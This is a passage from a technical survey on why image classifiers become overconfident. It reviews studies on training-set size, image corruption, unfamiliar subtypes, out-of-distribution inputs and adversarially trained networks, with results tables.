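L is the length of the true weight vector, r is L divided by the length of the fitted vector, θ is the angle between the two vectors, and Z is a standard Gaussian random number. Suppose L is 2 and the fitted weights are 10% too long and point 18 degrees away from the true direction. A predicted probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of 2.20. The first term shrinks this to 1.90, because part of the score came from chance patterns. The second term adds random variation, which lowers the average probability further because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1. The actual frequency is about 0.85.

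Bai and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 100 input values and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The classifier was overconfident at every size, and more so with fewer examples. A five-class version fitted to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, whose pixels are not Gaussian, was also overconfident. But when they replaced the sigmoid with a specially designed curve, the model was slightly underconfident, though in simulations only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. They note that penalizing large weights generally reduces the overconfidence.

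The theorem applies to CNNs only by analogy, because it requires many more examples than weights. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a CNN with 1.2 million parameters has 24 parameters per image. The formula also fails as a rule of thumb at that scale. In Alnemari and colleagues' experiments, the largest plain CNN was less overconfident than one a quarter of its size, although both were trained on the same images. CNNs may still resemble the theorem's classifier in that they can become overconfident just by fitting a finite sample, without memorising it.

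### A rare case missing from the training set

More data can also improve accuracy without changing confidence. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, proved this for a linear classifier with an artificial population of three inputs. Two are common and point in opposite directions, one in class 1 and the other in class 0. The third is rare and belongs to class 0, but it resembles the class 1 input because it lies at 45 degrees to it.

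If the rare input makes up one in 20n of the population, a training set of n examples has at most a 5% chance of containing it. A classifier that never saw it will assign it to class 1. If training allows large enough weights, the classifier's confidence will exceed any chosen level below 1, such as 0.99, on all three inputs. With 30n examples, the training set will probably include the rare input. The classifier will then get all three right, with confidence above the same level. (The proof actually uses 50n examples for the larger set. The stated 30n works if the rare input is somewhat more common, about one in 13n.)

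If class 1 stands for "tumour", the classifier trained on less data makes a confident false positive on harmless tissue that looks like a tumour. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and in this one, with n = 100, the classifier is wrong on only one input in 2,000.

### Training CNNs on fewer images

Zhao and colleagues found a much larger effect in a CNN. They trained a WideResNet, a ResNet with many filters per layer, on CIFAR-100 after removing 90% of the training images from half of the classes. In a separate experiment, they kept all the images but assigned random labels to 30% of those in half of the classes.

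| Training data for the class | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.841 | 0.909 | +0.068 |
| A tenth of the images | 0.396 | 0.728 | +0.332 |
| Clean labels | 0.768 | 0.781 | +0.013 |
| 30% random labels | 0.689 | 0.627 | −0.062 |

Confidence was 18 percentage points lower for the classes with fewer images, but accuracy was 45 points lower. Part of this difference comes from class imbalance. The network was trained on ten times as many images of the common classes, which would bias its predictions towards them, and a rare-class image mistaken for a common class is counted as an error on the rare class. But overconfidence also grew when Zhao and colleagues cut the whole training set to 60%, 10% and 5% of its original size, and they attribute this increase to falling accuracy.

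Random labels had the opposite effect and made the network underconfident. A small dataset with many labelling errors could therefore make a network either overconfident or underconfident.

In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested a wider range of training set sizes, from 1 to 5,000 images per class. The study used a CNN with three convolutional layers and images from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It trained five networks at each size, both plain and with six methods for estimating uncertainty, such as averaging an ensemble of five networks.

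With more training images, the networks became both more confident on test images and better calibrated. The simplest explanation is that accuracy rose faster than confidence. If so, a CNN does become less confident when data are scarce, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy. None of the six methods removed the problem, though ensembles were among the best calibrated.

Networks with larger training sets also made more weight updates. Every network trained for 100 epochs in batches of 64 images, which meant 100 updates with one image per class and about 78,000 with 5,000 per class. Longer training enlarges the logits, so some of the rise in confidence may come from the extra updates rather than the extra images. However, Valdenegro-Toro reports that training converged at every size.

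A better-calibrated network does not necessarily make fewer confident errors, because it may also exceed a fixed confidence threshold more often. Suppose a network trained on plenty of data gives 800 of 1,000 test images a confidence above 0.9 and misclassifies 4% of those, making 32 confident errors. A network trained on little data might give only 300 images such a confidence and misclassify 10% of those, making 30. The second network's confident predictions would be less reliable, but it would make slightly fewer confident errors. Average confidence and ECE do not show which network makes more confident errors, so one would have to count the errors above the threshold.

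In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained a 101-layer ResNet on subsets of ImageNet, using the same number of weight updates for every subset size. On small subsets, the network classified every training image correctly within a few thousand updates. After that, its error rate on held-out images mostly levelled off while its held-out loss kept rising. The researchers concluded that the network was becoming "unduly confident" rather than getting worse at choosing classes.

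They supported this with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number fitted on held-out images. This removed the rise in the loss without changing any predicted class, so the problem lay mainly in the size of the logits. One number may not be enough when data are scarce for only some classes. When Zhao and colleagues cut half of the CIFAR-100 classes to 5% of their images, temperature scaling improved calibration for the common classes but worsened it for the rare ones.

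Bornschein and colleagues also found that a small training set did not require a small network. Even with about 2.3 images per class, a ResNet with 16 times the usual number of parameters did no worse on held-out images than the standard one, once they corrected its confidence.

### Repeating the same images

A network that learns from a small dataset sees each image many times, so scarcity and repetition usually go together. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) separated them using CIFAR-5m, a set of about 5 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, repeated for 100 epochs. Test error and expected calibration error (ECE) rose together, almost in a straight line, as the set became smaller.

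They then trained another network on new images in every epoch. Its ECE stayed at or below 0.05 even early in training, when it still made many errors. Inaccuracy alone therefore did not make the network overconfident. The overconfidence appeared when a network kept training on the same images until it fitted them much better than new ones.

Carrell and colleagues summarise the pattern in a rule:

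test ECE ≤ test error − training error (approximately)

The rule rests on two observations: networks are usually well calibrated on their own training images, and the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error. The paper does not prove the rule and reports that it has exceptions. The comparison of repeated and new images used a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, but the second observation also held for several CNNs.

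The rule is least informative for networks that have memorised their training set. Their training error is zero, so the rule only limits ECE to the test error. A network that is overconfident at every level always meets this limit, because confidence cannot exceed 1. ECE can also be far below the limit. The largest plain CNN in the study by Alnemari and colleagues nearly memorised its training set, but its ECE was only about a third of its test error.

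A large dataset does not prevent overfitting if training goes on long enough. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a vision transformer on datasets of about 138 to 137,593 chest X-rays. At every size, the loss on new X-rays fell for the first 20 to 30 epochs and then rose until training ended at epoch 150, although the minimum was lower with all the data. The predicted probabilities stayed close to 0 or 1 as the loss rose, so they did not show that the model was getting worse.

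### When more data did not improve calibration

Other experiments found a weaker link between data and calibration, or none. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) trained fully connected networks, not convolutional ones, on 200 to 10,000 simulated examples to predict whether a column would buckle under compression. For ensembles of ten networks, more data lowered both error and ECE, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.73 to 0.98 on three datasets. For individual networks, it was 0.61 to 0.85. Across all the types of model they tested, it was 0.52, so a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration.

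Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, trained three sizes of ResNet on 500 to 10,000 medical images. On photographs of the retina, accuracy rose with the number of training images. Networks that started from random weights were much less accurate than those pretrained on ImageNet, but slightly better calibrated. In this experiment, networks that had learned from fewer images made more errors but were not more overconfident.

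The comparison also depended on the measure. Pretraining generally looked better on the Brier score, the squared difference between the softmax values and the correct answer, while results on ECE were mixed. As Sambyal and colleagues point out, the Brier score does not measure calibration alone, so a more accurate network can score better without being better calibrated.

Two experiments from 2026 found no clear benefit from more data. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* reports one of them, on a classifier that helps estimate properties of the universe from images of gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Increasing the training set from about 500,000 to 2 million images did not detectably reduce the classifier's overconfidence. Half a million images is already a large dataset, though,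 and the researchers could not rule out a benefit from ten times as many or more.

The other experiment used text instead of images. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the training data and by 6.6 points with all of it. ECE was highest with 10% of the data and lowest with 20%. Repeated runs differed by similar amounts, so these results are weak evidence that more data made calibration worse.

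Small datasets also make calibration harder to measure, because they usually leave few images for testing. If a perfectly calibrated network gives every test image a confidence of 0.8, chance alone will produce an average ECE of about 0.03 with 100 images and about 0.10 with 10. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* compares five networks on three sets of breast images and reports the highest ECEs on the smallest set, with a CNN trained from scratch doing worst. This is consistent with scarce data causing overconfidence, but the smallest set was also the most varied, and its few test images made the ECE estimates less reliable.

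### More images or more kinds of image

Most of these experiments create scarcity by drawing a random subset from a large dataset. The subset contains roughly the same mix of cameras, backgrounds and lighting as the full set, and the test images usually come from the same source. In practice, a small dataset often comes from one hospital, one road or one season. A network trained on it may learn misleading cues that would fail on some of the images in a random subset of a broader collection.

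In the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, the larger training set helps only because it is likely to contain the rare input. If all 30n examples came from a place where that input never occurs, the classifier would make the same confident false positive as one trained on n examples. Conversely, a single well-chosen example could help more than thousands of ordinary ones.

Much of the variety an object detector needs is in the background. A camera that films the same empty road for a year collects millions of images without pedestrians, but few images of the statues, posters and mannequins that a detector might mistake for people. To separate the effects of quantity and variety, an experiment would have to keep the number of training images fixed and change the number of places they came from.

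## Do confident errors increase on unusual inputs?

A network trained on images from one road or one hospital will eventually receive images of a different kind. To study the effect, researchers fix a trained network's weights and change only the input. The inputs range from slightly blurred images to images that contain no object.

Confident errors can increase in two ways. A network's wrong answers can become more confident on average, or confident wrong answers can make up a larger share of all its predictions. The average confidence of wrong answers can fall while that share rises, or the reverse.

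| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 400 |
| Average confidence of wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.9 | 20 | 80 |

Errors have lower confidence on average in fog, but a system that acts on every prediction with confidence above 0.9 makes 80 mistakes instead of 20.

Most experiments measure neither quantity directly. They report the expected calibration error (ECE), or the average confidence over all predictions, right and wrong. When average confidence exceeds accuracy, one can still work out a minimum for the confidence of the errors. Each wrong answer adds its whole confidence to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, while each right answer reduces the gap by however much its confidence falls short of 1. Therefore:

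average confidence of wrong answers ≥ (average confidence − accuracy) ÷ error rate

If average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.60, the wrong answers must have an average confidence of at least 0.50.

### Noise, blur and weather

Many of these experiments use ImageNet-C, a standard set of damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity.

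| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The software varies the corruptions where possible, so that, for example, each photograph gets its own pattern of fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network performs on corruptions it has not seen before. They also made a version for CIFAR-10 and designed one extra corruption for each group.

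The main score compares a network's error rates on corrupted images with those of AlexNet, an older CNN. For each of 15 corruptions, the network's error rates at five severities are added up and divided by AlexNet's total, and the 15 ratios are then averaged. A 50-layer ResNet scored 76.7%, so its error rate on corrupted images was on average about three-quarters of AlexNet's. The score counts an error made at a confidence of 0.3 the same as one made at 0.99, so it doesn't show whether errors became more confident.

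Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large test of calibration under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 damaged versions of its test set (16 corruptions at five intensities). Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 versions. The standard CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 0.288 or more on a quarter of them.

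| Network | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on undamaged images. It worked well on those and on lightly damaged images, but ECE rose sharply under heavier damage. They concluded that good calibration on an ordinary test set does not usually carry over to shifted images.

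They also plotted how many predictions exceeded each confidence level, and how accurate those predictions were, for Gaussian blur at the third intensity. These curves give the number of confident errors. But a single intensity can't show whether that number grows as the blur gets stronger, and the results over all 80 versions are for ECE, not the number of confident errors.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs. They trained only a final linear layer for each network, using undamaged images. They then tested each network on images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at several levels of severity. These are the results for a 50-layer ResNet, averaged over four datasets.

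| Severity | ECE with cloud | ECE with sensor noise | ECE with motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Cloud covers about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. At severity 5, a person might also fail to identify what lies under the cloud, so choosing the wrong class is excusable, but a network should not be highly confident in its choice.

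The 16 networks became less confident under the heaviest cloud, but not nearly enough to match their drop in accuracy. Their average accuracy fell from 0.84 on undamaged images to 0.15, while the ECE figures imply that average confidence fell from at least 0.80 to at most about 0.65. ECE does not always keep rising up to the highest severity. For an 18-layer ResNet under sensor noise, it reached 0.67 at severity 4 and then slipped to 0.65 at severity 5. By then the networks' average accuracy was only 0.08, close to guessing, so it had little further to fall.

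Lehmann and colleagues also counted wrong predictions with a confidence above 0.9, but only among the half of the images whose internal representation the corruption had moved furthest. These errors made up 9.9% of all test images, averaged over 15 of the networks and all three corruptions. Since the count leaves out half the images, the full share of confident errors must be at least as high. There is no matching figure for uncorrupted images, because the measure compares each corrupted image with its original. The count therefore shows that confident errors were common under corruption, but not how much more common they had become.

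The same severity level harms calibration more for some kinds of image damage than for others. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE separately for each corruption of CIFAR-100, using a vision transformer rather than a CNN. The network's average ECE rose from 0.108 on undamaged images to 0.157 at severity 1 and 0.330 at severity 5. But Gaussian noise at severity 1 gave an ECE of 0.254, worse than the 0.170 for a change of brightness at severity 5. Altered contrast barely raised ECE at severity 1, to 0.110, but raised it to 0.497 at severity 5. An average over corruptions is therefore a poor guide to calibration for a camera whose images mostly have one kind of damage.

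*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) plots ECE separately for right and wrong predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For wrong predictions, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose as the corruption became more severe. For right predictions, ECE equals the amount by which average confidence falls short of 1, and this rose too. Wrong answers therefore became more confident while right answers became less confident, which would make it harder to tell them apart by confidence.

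That result may not hold for a fixed network. The experiment used TENT, a method that keeps adjusting the network during testing so that its predictions concentrate on fewer classes. These adjustments could themselves raise the confidence of wrong answers. For fixed networks, there is strong evidence that ECE rises as images deteriorate, but it doesn't show whether wrong answers become more or less confident on average.

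### New varieties of a familiar thing

Corruption makes an image look worse, but a sharp, well-lit photograph can also be unfamiliar if it shows a variety of a known class that was missing from the training data. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) give the example of a network that learns "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats. The network must then classify a ship and a deer, which both have a correct answer because they belong to classes it has learned.

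They built larger versions of this test from existing datasets. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 others held back. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller sets of the same kind. In iNaturalist-25, the network must name the biological order of a plant or animal, and half of the 6,854 species appear only in testing. The table gives the results for a 50-layer ResNet, as percentages. In each pair, the first number is for subtypes in the training data and the second is for new ones.

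| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

The confidence column covers both right and wrong predictions, but it can still be used to show that errors with a confidence above 0.5 became more common on Living-17's new subtypes. On familiar subtypes, the network was wrong 10.8% of the time, so these confident errors made up at most 10.8% of predictions. On new subtypes, it was wrong 43.2% of the time, and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 27.6 points. If all of those errors had a confidence of 0.5 or less, they could account for at most 21.6 points. To make up the remaining 6 points, at least 12% of all predictions must have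 been errors with a confidence above 0.5. The true increase is probably much larger, since this calculation assumes the most favourable case at every step. The calculation doesn't show whether errors also increased above a stricter threshold, such as 0.9.

Su and colleagues then compared new subtypes with corruption. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs of familiar subtypes and interpolated between severities to estimate where each corruption lowered accuracy as much as the new subtypes had. At that point, averaged over the four datasets, corruption had lowered average confidence by 17.3 points and the new subtypes by 9.9. Corruption lowered confidence more on every dataset. On Living-17, the drops were 19.0 and 8.9 points, which left the network overconfident by about 18 points on the corrupted images and about 28 on the new subtypes.

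The comparison is fair in that it includes every corruption that could produce the right loss of accuracy, rather than a hand-picked one. Of the 15 corruptions, 14 qualified on ImageNet-25 and 11 each on Living-17 and Nonliving-26. Only three qualified on iNaturalist-25, because most of the others reduced accuracy too much even at the lowest severity. The corruption test also used only the 50-layer ResNet. Four other designs, including two more CNNs from the past decade or so, showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and confidence on new subtypes.

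For the same loss of accuracy, unfamiliar inputs that look normal are more dangerous than visibly degraded ones. Fog and noise reduce confidence, so more cases go to a person or another sensor. People can also see that a lens is dirty, and software can measure blur. These safeguards help little with a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal. In tests by Su and colleagues, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images flagged only 12% to 16% of the new subtypes on the three ImageNet-based datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist-25. They tested whole-image classifiers, but a pedestrian detector could have the same problem with unfamiliar background objects, such as a new style of statue.

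Severe corruption can reduce overall accuracy more than new subtypes do. Heavy sensor noise reduced the satellite networks' accuracy to near chance, while the ResNet in the table classified 45% to 64% of the new subtypes correctly.

The networks probably stay confident because they learn to ignore differences between subtypes. Labelling every breed "dog" doesn't require a network to represent the breeds separately. Su and colleagues measured how far each image lay from the nearest class centre in the network's internal features, and the new subtypes were slightly closer than the familiar ones. This fits the earlier explanation of the giraffe labelled "horse". Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet helped somewhat, reducing the rise in ECE on ImageNet-25 from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

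One of their experiments also bears on whether a training set needs more images or more kinds of image. They kept the number of training images per category fixed and varied how many subtypes those images covered. With one subtype per category, ECE was 31 points higher on new subtypes than on familiar ones. With four, the gap was 23 points, and the improvement came from variety. Results on ImageNet-25 are consistent with this. After training on 117 breeds of dog, the network stayed well calibrated on new breeds, and it was most overconfident in categories with few subtypes. However, the experiment covered only a small range, from one subtype to four, and subtypes are only one form of variety. Varying roads or hospitals instead might give a different result.

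### Images that belong to no class

Every answer to an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is wrong, so confident errors are easy to measure. The network's average confidence on these inputs is its average confidence when wrong, and the share of inputs with confidence above a threshold is the share of confident errors.

Hein and colleagues, whose theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, also tested ordinary networks on unrelated image collections. They set each network's threshold at the confidence that 95% of its own test images exceeded, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also exceeded it.

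| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | Share above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 37.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.654 | 12.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.492 | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.570 | 86.5% |
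| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.592 | 88.7% |

Each network was less confident on the unfamiliar images than on its own test set, where average confidence was 0.991 for digits, 0.949 for CIFAR-10 and 0.751 for CIFAR-100. Confident errors were still far more common on the unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.9% of its own test images, counting errors at every confidence level, but classified 78.3% of the house numbers with confidence above its threshold.

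The CIFAR-100 network shows why both columns matter. Its average confidence on house numbers was much lower than the CIFAR-10 network's, but more house numbers passed its threshold. The network is often unsure about its own test images too, so its threshold must be low to accept 95% of them. Many of the house numbers that pass would not count as confident errors under a fixed limit such as 0.9.

The digit network was most confident about letters, which resemble digits, and least confident about photographs and noise. This matches the pattern for new subtypes, but confidence doesn't always fall as inputs become stranger. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on smoothed noise (0.825) was higher than on any of the four collections of real images that Hein and colleagues tested it on.

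In use, OOD inputs arrive mixed with ordinary ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested such a mixture with a CNN that identifies bacteria from their DNA. The network was about 80% accurate on the ten classes of bacteria it had learned, and the test added bacteria from 60 other classes. Of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more, more than 35% were wrong, even with the best of the methods they tried. That proportion depends on the mixture as well as the network, and would be higher if more of the samples came from unknown bacteria.

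The most extreme inputs are those designed to produce high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took CNNs that performed well on ImageNet or on handwritten digits and searched for images that the networks would assign to each class with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters images and keeps those that score best, and gradient ascent, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. Both methods produced images that people could not recognise but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. One such image looked like television static and was labelled "lion".

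Nguyen and colleagues measured how much confidence a deliberate search can produce, not the average confidence of errors or their share among ordinary predictions. When Hein and colleagues showed their digit network smoothed noise, essentially none of the images passed its threshold. When they searched near each image, changing every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average confidence rose from 0.463 to 1.000. The same search reached 1.000 on their other three networks. A person trying to deceive a road camera system could search for such images, but ordinary use of the camera involves no such search.

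## Are less robust networks more often confidently wrong?

The experiments above changed the images and kept the network fixed. Comparing different networks on the same images tests more directly whether weak robustness and confident errors occur together. In the largest comparison of this kind, networks with little resistance to attack were more confident when they were wrong. But the robust networks were also less confident when they were right, which makes the result harder to interpret.

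### Networks trained to resist attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. To prepare a network for such attacks, adversarial training searches at each step for pixel changes that raise the network's loss on a training image, then trains the network on the altered image with its original label. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value can usually change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

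Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 adversarially trained networks from other teams and paired each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. They compared the pairs on unaltered images and under two attacks, PGD and Squares. PGD uses the network's weights to find changes to the image that cause errors, and many of the robust networks had been trained on PGD or a close relative. Squares makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs, and none of the networks had been trained on it.

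On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were less confident, especially when wrong. Under the PGD attack, the ordinary networks became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. This is partly because PGD searches for inputs with a high loss, and a confident wrong answer has the highest loss. Adversarial training makes it harder for the attack to raise the loss that far.

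Grabinski and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to see whether confidence could be used to spot errors. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC for two architectures.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
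| 18-layer ResNet, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| 28-layer WideResNet, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| 28-layer WideResNet, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks tended to be more confident in wrong predictions than in correct ones. On unaltered images, their confidence distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones slightly better than the robust networks' confidence did.

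The benefit is less certain for unfamiliar alterations. Both robust networks in the table did better under Squares, but the paper is inconsistent about the average over all networks. According to its results section, the robust networks did better under Squares and common corruptions, but according to its discussion, the two groups detect their errors equally well. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy corruption, the robust networks were much less confident in their wrong answers. However, their confidence predicted errors less well when the corruption changed the image's colours or contrast, as fog does.

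These averages also don't show which network makes more errors with high confidence. In one pair, the robust network classified 84.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and the ordinary one 95.3%. On 10,000 images, that is about 1,510 errors against 470. If 40% of the ordinary network's errors had a confidence above 0.9, the robust network would make fewer such errors only if less than about 12% of its errors were that confident.

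### Less confident does not mean better calibrated

Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images, against 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure cannot be the standard ECE, which has an upper limit:

ECE ≤ error rate × average confidence when wrong + accuracy × average shortfall from 1 when right

All but one of the ordinary architectures reached at least 85% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the first term is at most 0.10, so an ECE of 0.67 would require an average confidence of 0.37 or less on correct answers, but these networks were highly confident when correct.

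The paper's formula for ECE raises each gap between confidence and accuracy to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the standard ECE, and as p grows it approaches the gap in the worst group of predictions. The paper does not specify p. A gap of 0.67 is plausible for the worst group, but that group might contain very few predictions, so the figure is poor evidence that ordinary networks are badly calibrated overall.

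In contrast, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) independently measured an ECE of 4% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an average of 21% for robust ones in *RobustBench*, the public ranking from which Grabinski and colleagues took their robust networks. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. The highest ECE, 70%, was for a network with about 85% accuracy, so its average confidence must have been about 15%. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) also describes the 23 robust networks it examined as underconfident.

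Adversarial training probably produces this underconfidence by making the training images harder to classify. Logits grow most freely once a network classifies every training image correctly, which is much more difficult when an attacker has altered the images. Even the best robust networks in the ranking classified only about two-thirds of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network whose confidence suits attacked images will be underconfident on unaltered ones.

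Underconfidence is often the safer fault, because a system that refers doubtful cases to a person will refer too many instead of too few. But it did not make these networks better at detecting unfamiliar images. Croce and colleagues tested whether confidence could separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and textures. Networks given several kinds of adversarial training did worse on this test than ordinarily trained networks. Those trained against attacks that limit the total change to the image, instead of the change to each pixel, did about as well as ordinary ones.

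A network can stay accurate but become poorly calibrated, even under the attacks it was trained to resist. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on guaranteeing calibration in medical image classification, points out that a network's answer may stay correct while its confidence becomes far too high or too low.

### Comparing robust networks with each other

The networks in each of Grabinski and colleagues' pairs differed in more than robustness. The robust ones came from many teams, some of which used extra training data. The ordinary CIFAR networks were all trained with one recipe and no extra data.

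*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) removed most of these differences by comparing several kinds of adversarial training with the same architecture, image augmentation, training budget and type of attack. Its main score, AUGRC, is the share of images that the network both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every acceptance threshold from accepting no answers to accepting them all. Lower is better. The table compares the basic form of adversarial training with IKL-AT, a newer method, on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages.

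| | Basic | IKL-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Accuracy, attacked | 51.6 | 56.2 |
| AUGRC, unaltered | 2.79 | 3.48 |
| AUGRC, corrupted | 5.58 | 6.40 |
| AUGRC, attacked | 12.32 | 11.27 |

IKL-AT resisted attacks better than the basic method and was about equally accurate on unattacked images, but it let through more errors on those images. Under attack, it let through fewer errors because it made fewer. If a network's wrong answers were always its least certain ones, its AUGRC would be half the square of its error rate. These ideal values under attack are 11.7% for the basic method and 9.6% for IKL-AT. IKL-AT's AUGRC was further above its ideal value, so even then its uncertainty was a poorer guide to its errors.

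The differences on unaltered and corrupted images are not much larger than the variation between the three training runs for each method, so they are weak evidence that extra robustness makes confidence less useful. They do suggest that extra robustness doesn't reliably make confidence more useful.

Under attack, the remaining errors were often confident. When Sournac and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5% among accepted answers, three strong existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images. Their new method also trains the network to keep its uncertainty stable under attack. Averaged over unaltered and attacked images, it improved both accuracy (71.8%, against 70.3% for the best existing method) and AUGRC (6.5%, against 7.7%). Robustness and useful confidence are therefore compatible, but training may have to aim at both.

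### Newer networks on shifted photographs

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested robustness without deliberate attacks by comparing networks of different generations on ordinary and shifted photographs. The best networks of the time, such as vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors, and their calibration worsened less under shift. This suggested that improving accuracy might also solve the calibration problem.

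In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) repeated the comparison with newer networks and found a more complicated pattern. They tested six families of networks on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it.

| Network | Type | Generation | Pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CNN | Older | No |
| Swin | Transformer | Older | No |
| ViT | Transformer | Older | Yes |
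| ConvNeXt | CNN | Newer | Yes |
| BEiT | Transformer | Newer | Yes |
| EVA | Transformer | Newer | Yes |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer networks were mostly underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident.

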